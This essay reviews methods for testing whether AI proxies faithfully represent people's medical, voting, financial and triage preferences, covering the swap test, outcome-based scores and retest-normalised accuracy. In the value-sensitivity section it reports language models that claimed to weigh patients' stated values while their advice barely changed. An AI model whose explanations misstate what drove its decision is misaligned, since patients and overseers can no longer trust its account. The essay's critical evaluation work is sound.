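If A is worth one unit more than B, the patient picks A 73% of the time, so even a predictor that had the patient's exact weights could expect to be right only 73% of the time on that question. If the difference is three units, it could expect to be right 95% of the time. The highest score a predictor can expect therefore depends on how the researchers set up the simulation, which is another reason not to compare the result with a relative's 68%.

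Real people are harder to predict than synthetic patients because the formula leaves out some of what affects their choices. They may refuse to trade one feature against another. For example, a man might reject any treatment that his children would have to pay for. A synthetic patient has only the features that the researchers put into the model, and GPT-4 is given a value for each one. A real proxy would also have to predict choices that depend on things nobody thought to record. A woman might choose differently after reading the word "ventilator" because she watched her brother die on one.

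Nolan, Balch and colleagues departed further from the scenario test in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*. They wrote cases about 50 imaginary incapacitated patients and gave each five different profiles of values, in formats that included numerical rankings, questionnaires and short narratives. Language models recommended whether to give the treatment. Three experts rated the recommendations out of five, with an average of 3.92 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The ratings were highest when the values came as a short narrative.

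The patients were fictional, so they had made no prior choices to compare with the recommendations. The experts judged whether the advice fitted a written profile, which mainly tests reading comprehension. This test is useful because a proxy that misreads a clear statement of values is useless. But the hard part is predicting how someone would apply her values to a situation she never described, and the study had no real patient's answer to check such a prediction against.

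If an AI system can't infer the preferences of a simulated patient who follows a short formula, it probably won't do better with a real one. But a system that succeeds in the simulation may still fail with real patients.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied choices between two patients who both needed a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Language models saw 20 choices by one person and had to predict that person's next choice. The examples barely helped them, though simple statistical models fitted to the same 20 choices did well, which suggests that the language models failed to use the information about the individual that the examples contained.

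### The swap test

Researchers can use a swap test to check whether a proxy uses its information about the person it represents. They build a proxy for each participant, give everyone the same scenarios, and score every proxy against every participant's answers. If a proxy predicts other participants' choices as well as those of the person it represents, its score doesn't come from knowledge of that person.

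Here is an invented example with three people and 20 scenarios. Each cell shows how many answers matched.

| | Ana's answers | Ben's answers | Carol's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's proxy | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Ben's proxy | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Carol's proxy | 14 | 14 | 16 |

The proxies match the people they represent 80% of the time and other people 65% of the time. The 15-point difference is the gain from personalization. A rule that always predicts the majority's choice makes the same predictions for all three people, so every row of its table would be the same and the difference would be zero, however high its agreement rate.

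Researchers can run the same test on relatives without collecting new data. In Bryant and colleagues' first stroke scenario, surrogates matched their own patients 96.0% of the time and would have matched randomly chosen other patients about 95.1% of the time, so knowing the patient improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

For a single scenario, the swap test is almost the same calculation as the numerator of kappa. Its practical advantages are that a doctor can understand a difference in percentage points without training in statistics, and that researchers can choose whose answers to swap.

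The second advantage matters because a proxy might distinguish between people only by age or religion. The invented CareDecider software predicted that a woman would want treatment mainly because she was strongly religious. Swapping her proxy with an atheist's would probably make hers look very personal. A stricter test would swap it only with the proxies of other strongly religious women of about her age. If the difference disappeared, the software's prediction reflected what such women tend to want, not anything specific to her. The same test would work for digital twins, which are models that researchers build to imitate particular people.

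The difference may be small even for a good proxy if everyone answers the scenarios alike, since no proxy could then show an advantage. A proxy can also achieve a large difference by repeating what the person said last time. ACPAgent, the proxy in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, did little else and might well pass this test, so researchers still have to check whether a proxy anticipates changes of mind.

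Fifty participants produce 2,450 swapped pairs, but the pairs are not independent. A sensible analysis would calculate the personal advantage for each participant and base the confidence interval on those 50 figures, accounting for the comparisons they share.

### What happens when the stated values change?

The swap test needs real people's answers. Researchers can do a rougher check without them by keeping the medical facts the same, changing what the patient says she values, and seeing whether the advice changes. Basu (2026) did this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with four language models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

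Basu used two cases from the records of US patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case appeared once with no stated preferences and 12 times with a statement added, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects, including risk, cost and the burden of treatment. Four models each recommended a treatment for every version and rated how aggressive it was on a scale from 1 to 5, which made 104 trials.

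The models reported taking the patient's values into account in every trial with a stated preference, but their average ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four points available. Basu also describes the shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't fit the paper's figures. Statements about risk and quality of life had the most effect.

The advice didn't always change in the expected direction either. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the rating should move, giving 16 checks per model across the two cases. The rating moved as expected in all 16 checks for DeepSeek-R1, 12 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and 10 for Gemini.

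Claude and Gemini rated their advice at 2 when the patient had expressed no preference, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower the rating by only one point. Some advice also shouldn't change much with the patient's preferences, since a doctor would want to investigate chest discomfort in almost anyone, whatever they felt about side effects. These figures are a rough guide to how such systems behave, because the models rated their own advice and the test covered only two cases.

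Because what the models reported differed from what they recommended, an explanation that mentions a woman's love of independence is weak evidence that it affected the recommendation. Basu tried several prompts to narrow the gap, with little success. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average shift. Making it score each option against several criteria raised the number of shifts in the right direction from four out of eight to five, in a single case.

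This kind of test mainly lacks a standard for how much the advice should change, which real principals could supply. A researcher could ask a woman whether she would still refuse CPR if she had a grandchild due in the spring, then make the same change to the profile her proxy uses. If her answer changes and the proxy's doesn't, the proxy has missed something about her, even if it predicted her original answer correctly.

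## How is a match defined when the decision affects other people or money?

The decision whether to attempt CPR mostly affects the patient, so it makes sense to check whether the proxy's answer matches hers. But a proxy might also vote, handle money or decide which of two patients to treat first, and the harm from a wrong answer can then range from none to a great deal. For such decisions, researchers have tried comparing the result for the group, the risks the proxy accepts, and the weight it gives to considerations such as a patient's age.

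### Would the group have reached the same result?

Suppose five neighbours are voting on whether to pay for a new lift. Meera opposes it, but she is in hospital, and her AI proxy votes yes. If three of the other four favour the lift, they will get it whichever way the proxy votes. If the other four are split evenly, the proxy's mistake decides the vote, and Meera has to help pay for a lift that her own vote would have stopped.

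One proxy could vote against Meera's wishes five times in ten without changing any result. Another could do so only once in ten but change the only result she cared about. Meera would probably prefer the first proxy, even though the second has the higher agreement rate.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a proxy by the result. They think that copying someone's behaviour exactly is too strict a test in one way, because much of what people write in a discussion has no effect on the decision. It is also too weak, because small differences can grow as the discussion goes on. Their measure is roughly:

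representation gap = the largest difference, across the decision procedures considered, between the expected payoffs with the person taking part and with the proxy taking part

A payoff is how much a participant gains from the outcome. Taking the largest difference in payoff across decision procedures guards against relying on one that hides the proxy's errors. Suppose Meera opposes a lift that all four of her neighbours want, but her proxy votes yes. The error is harmless under majority rule, but it removes her veto if the building requires unanimity.

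The experiment used data from 1,662 online discussions of political questions, each with three to five people in the UK. The participants wrote their opinions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write the criticisms in the participants' place. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's criticism made much the same point in different words, while the smaller model's response only expressed agreement with the draft.

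When the trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all. However, another AI model made these estimates, not the participants. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be the strongest evidence, and they intend their proxies for simulations, not real decisions.

The experiment also shows how a group can hide a bad proxy. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism with a model's, an AI judge found little difference between the resulting statements across models, including untrained ones. The differences were larger when they replaced everyone's criticism. The likely reason is that the mediator tended to ignore criticisms that were out of line with the rest.

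Voting is forgiving in the same way. If the proxy is no more likely to be wrong in close votes than in others, then:

chance of the same result = 1 − (chance of a wrong vote × chance that the vote is decisive)

If each of Meera's four neighbours is equally likely to vote yes or no, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, and only then does her vote decide the result. A proxy that tossed a coin would therefore produce the same result as Meera's own vote 81% of the time. With 100 other voters, the figure would be 96%. An outcome score, like an agreement rate, needs a baseline, and a coin toss is a good first one.

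AI proxies can match the outcome of a vote much better than they match individual ballots. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had language models use each voter's background, political interests and priorities to fill in ballots for residents of Aarau, a Swiss town that let its citizens choose which local projects to fund. On a measure that compares choices pair by pair, the models' ballots were on average 5.7% consistent with the real ones and 28% consistent with those in an earlier survey. Under two voting rules meant to represent voters proportionally, the winning projects were 69.9% consistent on average.

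The voting rule probably explains much of this result. Under equal shares, one of the two rules, each voter gets an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supported. Cheap projects need few supporters, so many of them win regardless of who votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that 84% of the winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters missing. This stability is good for the town, but it makes the result a poor test of whether the AI voters represented individual people.

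*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies models that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes. It counts a result as faithful if it matches the result under either full or partial turnout. An absent voter would want the result to match the one under full turnout, but a match with partial turnout may only mean that her delegate made no difference.

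Even if the lift would have gone ahead anyway, Meera could reasonably object to the proxy's vote. Her neighbours now think she supported the lift, and they may be surprised when she complains about the bill. A test of a voting proxy should therefore report both how often it voted as the person it represents would have and how often its mistakes changed the result.

### Habermolt: letting people correct their representative

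*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can join discussions by itself when it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion and ranks the consensus statements that agents have proposed, and the site uses all the rankings to pick a winner. Users can edit or withdraw their agent's contributions at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

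Unlike the scenario test, this lets a user such as Meera object to a particular vote, including one on a question nobody had thought to ask her beforehand. But she would have to look at the vote first. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one, although the site emails users weekly about the action most likely to misrepresent them.

The other 83 were not necessarily satisfied. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user's involvement began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the agents were partly giving the language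 model's usual view. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

Revisions are also hard to score. A user may edit an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because she has changed her mind, and only the first is the agent's mistake. Low and colleagues suggest asking which it was. Correcting the agent's notes affects what it writes in future, but its earlier contributions to similar discussions remain unchanged unless the user finds and edits each one.

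Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, written by two of the site's creators, acknowledges that predicting what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. The right to correct a proxy gives the least protection to the people who most need a proxy. For example, if Meera is unconscious for a month, her neighbours may sign the contract for the lift before she can object.

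### Would the proxy take the same risks?

Decisions about money let researchers measure how bad a mistake is. Suppose Tom values a 50% chance of £100 the same as a certain £40. Proxy A acts as if the gamble were worth £45, and proxy B as if it were worth £20. A researcher offers each proxy a choice between the gamble and a certain sum.

| Certain sum | Tom | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |
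| £25 | Gambles | Gambles | Takes the £25 |
| £42 | Takes the £42 | Gambles | Takes the £42 |
| £60 | Takes the £60 | Takes the £60 | Takes the £60 |

Both proxies match three of Tom's four choices, so they have the same agreement rate. But A's mistake costs him only £2 by his own valuation, because it gives up £42 for a gamble he values at £40, while B's mistake costs him £15. Comparing the proxies' valuations with Tom's shows that A is much closer to him.

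Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of teaching a proxy this trade-off between risk and reward. They had 267 US adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made choices in 13 new pairs. One proxy, based on Claude Opus 4.5, was given a participant's first 13 choices, while another was given only the instructions. Participants had a reason to take the task seriously because their bonus might depend on a lottery that a proxy had chosen.

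The proxy given the choices matched 74% of the new decisions, and the one given the instructions matched 71%. With no information about the person, the model matched 65%. This score still counts matching choices, so it tests the trade-off only indirectly. But a standard economic model of each person's attitude to risk matched 75%, about the same as the better proxy.

Two past choices were enough to produce as good a match as the written instructions, provided the choices were informative. They could be hard, such as those between lotteries with similar average payouts, or designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised the match only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers such questions the same way.

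People seem to have trouble putting their attitude to risk into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's 13 choices, a proxy that followed them had a match rate of 73%. The proxy with past choices did better for 46% of participants, the one with instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Some of these differences must be luck, since one question in 13 changes the match rate by almost eight percentage points.

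Participants were also poor at picking the more accurate proxy. Excluding ties, 56% did so, which is not clearly better than chance. A principal's confidence in her proxy is therefore weak evidence that it takes the risks she would.

Some people's choices do not fit a single trade-off. For example, many would prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one pattern of this kind. Both proxies were less accurate for people who showed more of these patterns, and the proxy with written instructions lost more accuracy.

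A person can also object to a proxy that copies her choices faithfully. Someone who buys lottery tickets every week might still tell her proxy never to gamble with her savings. When Ellis and Huang gave models a person's past choices and written instructions that conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. I think a clear instruction should win, because the person meant the proxy to act on it, and her past choices should fill the gaps. She should also judge the proxy by the bets it makes rather than their results, so if it loses a gamble she would have taken, it has still represented her correctly.

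### Does the proxy weigh patients' claims as the person would?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment, which studies decisions on which trusted experts may disagree. Its main example has been battlefield triage, where a medic must decide which casualties to treat first. The principal is the medic, not the patients. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted humans and an algorithm the same scenarios and compare the attributes their decisions revealed.

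An attribute is a tendency in how someone decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

- favouring patients who were not to blame for what happened
- favouring patients from one's own unit
- protecting one's own safety
- searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones

Researchers give each option in a scenario a value for an attribute. In an example from Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, a medic can first treat a soldier from his own unit or an enemy fighter, both badly hurt. On a scale of favouritism towards one's own side, treating the soldier has a value of 100 and treating the enemy has a value of 10. The AI system's score, with the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is:

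alignment score = 1 − |average value of the AI's choices − target value|

The original formula lacks the absolute-value bars, which are needed because a system that fell short of the target would otherwise score above 1. The target can come from a human medic's own decisions. A language model estimates the value of each option, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. Adams and colleagues found that this method improved the average alignment score by 31% over a model that chose without a target.

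The score can be used to compare a medic and an AI system that have faced different scenarios, and it shows how they differ. But averaging can hide complete disagreement. Suppose a medic treats his own soldier in one scenario and the enemy in another, and the values are again 100 and 10 in both. His average is 55. An AI system that makes the opposite choice in both scenarios also averages 55, so it gets a perfect alignment score even though none of its choices match his. He may have treated the enemy in the second scenario because that man was bleeding faster, which the attribute does not measure.

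McVay and colleagues tested whether medics trust an AI system more when its attributes are like theirs. Among 64 military medical staff, alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation. The preference was clearer when participants had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned system, and those willing to delegate picked the aligned one 85% of the time. The attribute scores also predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality triage exercise, including the order they treated patients in.

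A medic could still object to a system that had copied him accurately. In the example of the soldier and the enemy, the rules told the medic to treat both sides neutrally. The system without a target followed the rules and treated the enemy, while the one with a favouritism target of 90 treated the soldier. A medic whose answers produced that target might be ashamed of it and want the system to follow the rules. He would need to say so in advance, because the programme's second phase aims to delegate decisions without a human overseeing each one (Kitware, *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*).

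A proxy's decisions can also match people's preferences on each attribute separately but not when attributes are combined. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early dataset from this line of work in which most scenarios test a single attribute. *Who Gets the Kidney?* shows why single-attribute tests may not be enough. When two patients differed only in age or only in how much they drank, language models generally agreed with most people in preferring the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

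The differences appeared when the models weighed one attribute against another. The study compared them with 289 people who had chosen between patients differing in age, drinking and general health. People generally put age first, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. These are older models and the cases are simplified, but testing one attribute at a time would miss the same fault in a newer model.

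The models also rarely chose to toss a coin, which people did fairly often. A doctor may decide on a coin toss after careful thought, because she thinks neither patient has the stronger claim. Suppose she would toss a coin in 100 cases, and her proxy always chooses the lighter drinker. The proxy would match the coin's result about half the time, as any other proxy would. But lighter drinkers would get about 50 of the kidneys by coin toss and all 100 from the proxy. To detect this difference, researchers have to offer the coin toss as an answer and look at who gets the kidneys across many cases.

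Training improved the models' predictions of people's choices more than their predictions of when people wanted a coin toss. After four models were trained on the pooled decisions of 132 people, the best one's accuracy on new cases rose from 58% to 77%. When a coin toss was one of the options, the trained models chose it much more often than before training, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a coin toss.

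A doctor can check a short list of priorities more easily than hundreds of separate decisions. If she saw that her proxy always treated patients' drinking as more important than their age, she could reject it before it allocated any kidneys. Patients bear the consequences of the proxy's decisions but cannot reject it, because it represents the doctor.

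## How much agreement is possible when people do not always agree with themselves?

If the woman in intensive care had answered her forty questions again two weeks later, she would probably have changed a few answers, even if nothing had happened to her in between. A proxy that matched all her first answers would then have missed some of the second set. So 100% agreement isn't a realistic target, and some researchers look for a better one by asking people the same questions twice.

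The share of questions that a person answers the same way both times is the retest rate. Dividing a proxy's score by it gives:

normalised accuracy = agreement rate / retest rate

If a proxy matches 72% of a woman's answers and she repeats 80% of them when asked again, its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. The reasoning is that nobody should expect software to predict her answers better than she can reproduce them. Two large studies of digital twins have used this measure.

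### A thousand two-hour interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, asking 99 scripted questions on subjects from childhood to household bills and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

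The researchers gave a language model a participant's interview transcript in its prompt and had it answer the survey as that person. Other versions used the person's demographic details, their answers to other survey questions, or both the interview and the survey answers. The researchers always removed the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because they closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions.

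Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Later papers report slightly different figures for how close the AI came to that rate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives a normalised accuracy of 85% for models built from interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives 86% for models built from interviews and surveys.

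Both figures are out of date. Park and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With interviews and surveys together, the new model matched 72.8% of answers, a normalised accuracy of 92%. With interviews alone, it matched 69.4%, a normalised accuracy of 88%. The revised paper gives GPT-4o a normalised accuracy of 86% with interviews and surveys together and 83% with interviews alone. The latter may have fallen from 85% because of the dropped questions.

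Knowing more about people did not help predict how much money they would give, send or contribute to others in the games. None of these versions predicted a participant's choices better than guessing the average choice. An interview may be good at capturing what people say about themselves without showing what they do when money is at stake.

### Can a proxy beat the retest rate?

Suppose a woman has a settled view on every question in a yes-or-no test but departs from it 10% of the time, perhaps because she misreads the question or is tired. If she takes the test twice, her two answers to a question match when both express her settled view (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so her retest rate is 82%. A proxy that always gives her settled view matches 90% of her answers, so its normalised accuracy is 90 / 82, or about 110%.

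This happens because both answers in a retest can be wrong about her view, whereas the proxy gets it right every time. Real models are also more consistent than the people they imitate. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-and-survey model twice for 200 participants, it repeated 95% of its survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs.

| How often she gives her usual answer | Retest rate | Best possible agreement | Normalised accuracy |
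|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 118% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 121% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A proxy with a normalised accuracy of 92% may therefore have more than eight points left to gain, depending on how people's inconsistency is distributed across questions. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 88.4% of their answers to questions with two options. If everyone had the same small chance of departing from their usual answer on every question, a perfect proxy could match about 94% of answers. If they always gave the same answer to 77% of the questions and answered the rest at random, it could match only 88%. Both patterns produce the same retest rate, so asking people twice can't distinguish them.

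Memory can push the retest rate too high, because participants who remember their first answers may repeat them to be consistent. Park and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared their results with earlier estimates of the survey's reliability, which were based on people who answered it three times at two-year intervals. On 131 shared questions, the average correlation between participants' two sets of answers was 0.81, while the earlier estimates averaged 0.73. Those estimates already allowed for real changes of opinion, so some of Park's participants were probably remembering their answers.

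Averaging people's normalised scores can also inflate the result. Suppose a proxy matches 70% of each of two people's answers, and one person repeats 90% of her own answers on a retest while the other repeats 60%. The proxy's normalised accuracy is 78% for the first and 117% for the second, which averages to 97%. Dividing the average agreement by the average retest rate gives 93%. This probably explains an odd result on Park and colleagues' personality test. The best simulation's answers had an average correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers, and participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.95 with their own on the retest, but the normalised figure was 1.00.

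### The baseline rises too

Normalising raises every proxy's score by the same factor, including the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer. Park and colleagues report that rule's accuracy on 132 of their questions. The last column below shows how far each method gets from the rule's score to the retest rate:

share of the gap closed = (agreement rate − majority baseline) / (retest rate − majority baseline)

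| Source of the prediction | Agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 57.2% | 73% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 58.6% | 74% | 6% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 87% | 51% |
| Interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 91% | 68% |
| The person, two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that uses nothing about the individual gets 73%, which makes 91% less impressive. The model still closed about two-thirds of the gap between that rule and the retest rate, which is good evidence that it used what it knew about each person. The share of the gap closed can also exceed 100%, since the retest rate isn't a true ceiling, but a model can't raise it just by knowing what most people think.

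The 30 questions about social and moral attitudes are probably the closest to decisions about life support. The best model matched 69% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 79% of their own, so the model's normalised accuracy was 87%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for the model and 0.62 for the participants, so the model's kappa was only about 65% of theirs. When the model had only the interview, its kappa was 44% of theirs.

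*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins of 2,058 Americans. The participants answered 500 questions in four waves, which took each person an average of 2.42 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, the first twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate, which is about 87.7% of the retest benchmark.

Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, pointed out that nobody had compared these twins with simpler models. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If someone answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin predicts 6, the twin scores 0.833.

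The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748. The same language model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of other answers in each person's file added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped a little more with predicting who would answer higher or lower than other people, where the correlation was 0.20 with the full file, 0.15 with only demographic facts and 0.08 with neither.

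Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers. Park and colleagues later tested their own models for the same problems, roughly as follows:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the twin agrees more with the language model's generic answers than with the person.
- **Stereotyping:** it agrees more with a prediction from the person's demographic details than with the person.
- **Representation bias:** it is more accurate for some groups than others, for example by education or income.
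- **Ideological bias:** its answers lean further left or right than the person's.
- **Hyper-rationality:** in games for money, it makes choices closer to those that would earn the most than people do.

The combined interview-and-survey model passed the individuation test, matching the person's answers on 73% of questions and a generic model's on 64%. It still had the problem with money. Its better results may come partly from a newer language model, but its task was also easier, because it predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, so I think their study is the better guide to how a proxy would do in a medical emergency that its principal had never considered.

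Wang and colleagues tested whether researchers could use twins to survey fewer people. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 data and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. As they point out, shuffling the predicted answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, although a swap test would detect the shuffling. Newer models and more information about each person improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey.

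### People change their answers to moral dilemmas

People waver most on difficult questions, which makes normalised accuracy misleading in another way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

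On three of the six repeated questions, almost all participants chose the same patient, and they departed from their own usual choice in at most 1% of cases. On the other three, participants were divided, and they departed from their usual choice in 12% to 14% of cases. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time.

These percentages aren't retest rates, but we can estimate the retest rates from them. On one contested question, the average person would have given the same answer on two occasions about 79% of the time. Always predicting the more popular patient would match 63% of all the answers, for a normalised accuracy of 80%. On one of the easy questions, the same rule would match 99% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 101%. Normalising therefore adds 17 points to the rule's score on the contested question but only two on the easy one. A test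 of hard questions could make a rule that ignores individual differences look like a fairly good proxy.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. AI models trained on people's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and errors for the unstable group became more frequent over time. A proxy's average score may therefore hide the difference between good predictions for people with firm views and poor ones for people who waver.

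### Slips, indecision and changes of mind

A person may give a different answer when asked the same question again because she made a careless mistake, can't decide, or has changed her mind. A single retest rate combines all three, although they have different consequences for a proxy.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues found. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases. The window could catch only mistakes that people noticed, so it doesn't rule out misreadings. Answers that went against someone's usual choice also took longer, on one question an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. People who were clicking through would probably have answered faster. Researchers can estimate how often someone is careless by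 repeating a few easy questions, because somebody who changes her answer to those is probably not paying attention.

Indecision is a better fit for why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight they gave to factors such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants were less consistent when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about the same kind of dilemma, found that some participants had no clear strategy and others wanted more information before making a firm judgment. Undecided people tend to go back and forth even within one session, so researchers can check for indecision by repeating a question on the same day and offering "unsure" as an answer.

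When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two interview participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. In the larger kidney study, models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions increased. Random slips alone would not produce that pattern. Some participants' choices had come to depend on fewer of the patients' characteristics, but it is hard to know whether they had worked out what mattered to them or had got tired of reading.

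Researchers need to ask the same question more than twice to tell a change of mind from indecision. A woman who refuses CPR in two sessions and accepts it in the next two has probably changed her mind, while one who refuses, accepts, refuses and accepts probably hasn't decided. If researchers had asked only in the second and third sessions, they would have seen each woman change her answer once.

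With a large group and three sessions, correlations can do the same job. Random error lowers the correlation between any two sessions equally, while real change lowers the correlation between the first and the last more than between neighbouring sessions. If error is equally common each time, then:

reliability = (*r*<sub>12</sub> × *r*<sub>23</sub>) / *r*<sub>13</sub>

Here *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between answers in the first and second sessions, and so on. If the correlation is 0.72 between neighbouring sessions and 0.65 between the first and third, reliability is about 0.80, so some of the disagreement is random error and some is real change. If all three correlations were 0.72, reliability would be 0.72 and there would be no sign of real change. Park and colleagues compared their own results with earlier estimates from a method of this kind.

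Their study also suggests that some influences on people's answers last less than two weeks. The interview-and-survey model matched 72.8% of the answers from the first round, when participants had supplied the information in its prompt, but 70.7% of those from the second. The match rate for the model that used demographic details hardly changed, from 60.4% to 60.3%. A person's survey answers probably reflect a passing mood, or how she read the questions that day, as well as her lasting views. Researchers should therefore build a proxy from answers given on one day and test it on answers from another.

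How to score the proxy depends on why the person changed her answer. If she slipped, asking her three times and using the most frequent answer helps. Someone who departs from her settled view 10% of the time will give it at least twice out of three in 97% of cases, so a proxy that knows her view will score 97% instead of 90%. If she is undecided, the most frequent answer would suggest a preference she doesn't have, and it would be better to check whether the proxy also predicts that she is unsure. If she has changed her mind, the proxy should match her latest view, as long as she was still capable of making the decision when she expressed it, though changes brought on by illness are harder to judge. A proxy built from her old answers would then need new ones, however well it had predicted the first set.

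## Do choices about an imagined illness hold when the illness comes?

A person can give steady answers while she is well and still want something else once she is ill. Persistence is the share of prior choices that a person would still make once the imagined situation is real. Suppose the woman in intensive care refused CPR in ten scenarios while she was well. If she would still refuse it in seven of them when they were real, her persistence on those ten choices is 70%. Researchers can't observe her in all ten conditions, so they interview people several times as they age, fall ill and sometimes recover, and look for changes in their answers.

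### How many patients change their minds?

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed what they wanted. Some studies asked about particular treatments, some about where the patient would like to die, and some about general goals such as living longer or being comfortable. The reviewers counted a patient as having changed if an answer differed even once during the study, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several.

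Under this definition, the more often researchers ask, the more patients appear to change their minds. If a woman departs from her settled view one time in ten, the chance that she gives different answers at least once is 18% with two interviews, 27% with three and 52% with seven, although she never changes her mind. The studies in the review had between two and seven rounds. Among the 15 better ones, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round. Murali and colleagues think this shows that wishes change quickly and that infrequent interviews miss the changes. They may be right, but ordinary inconsistency would produce the same pattern. A few of the studies also counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would make change look less common.

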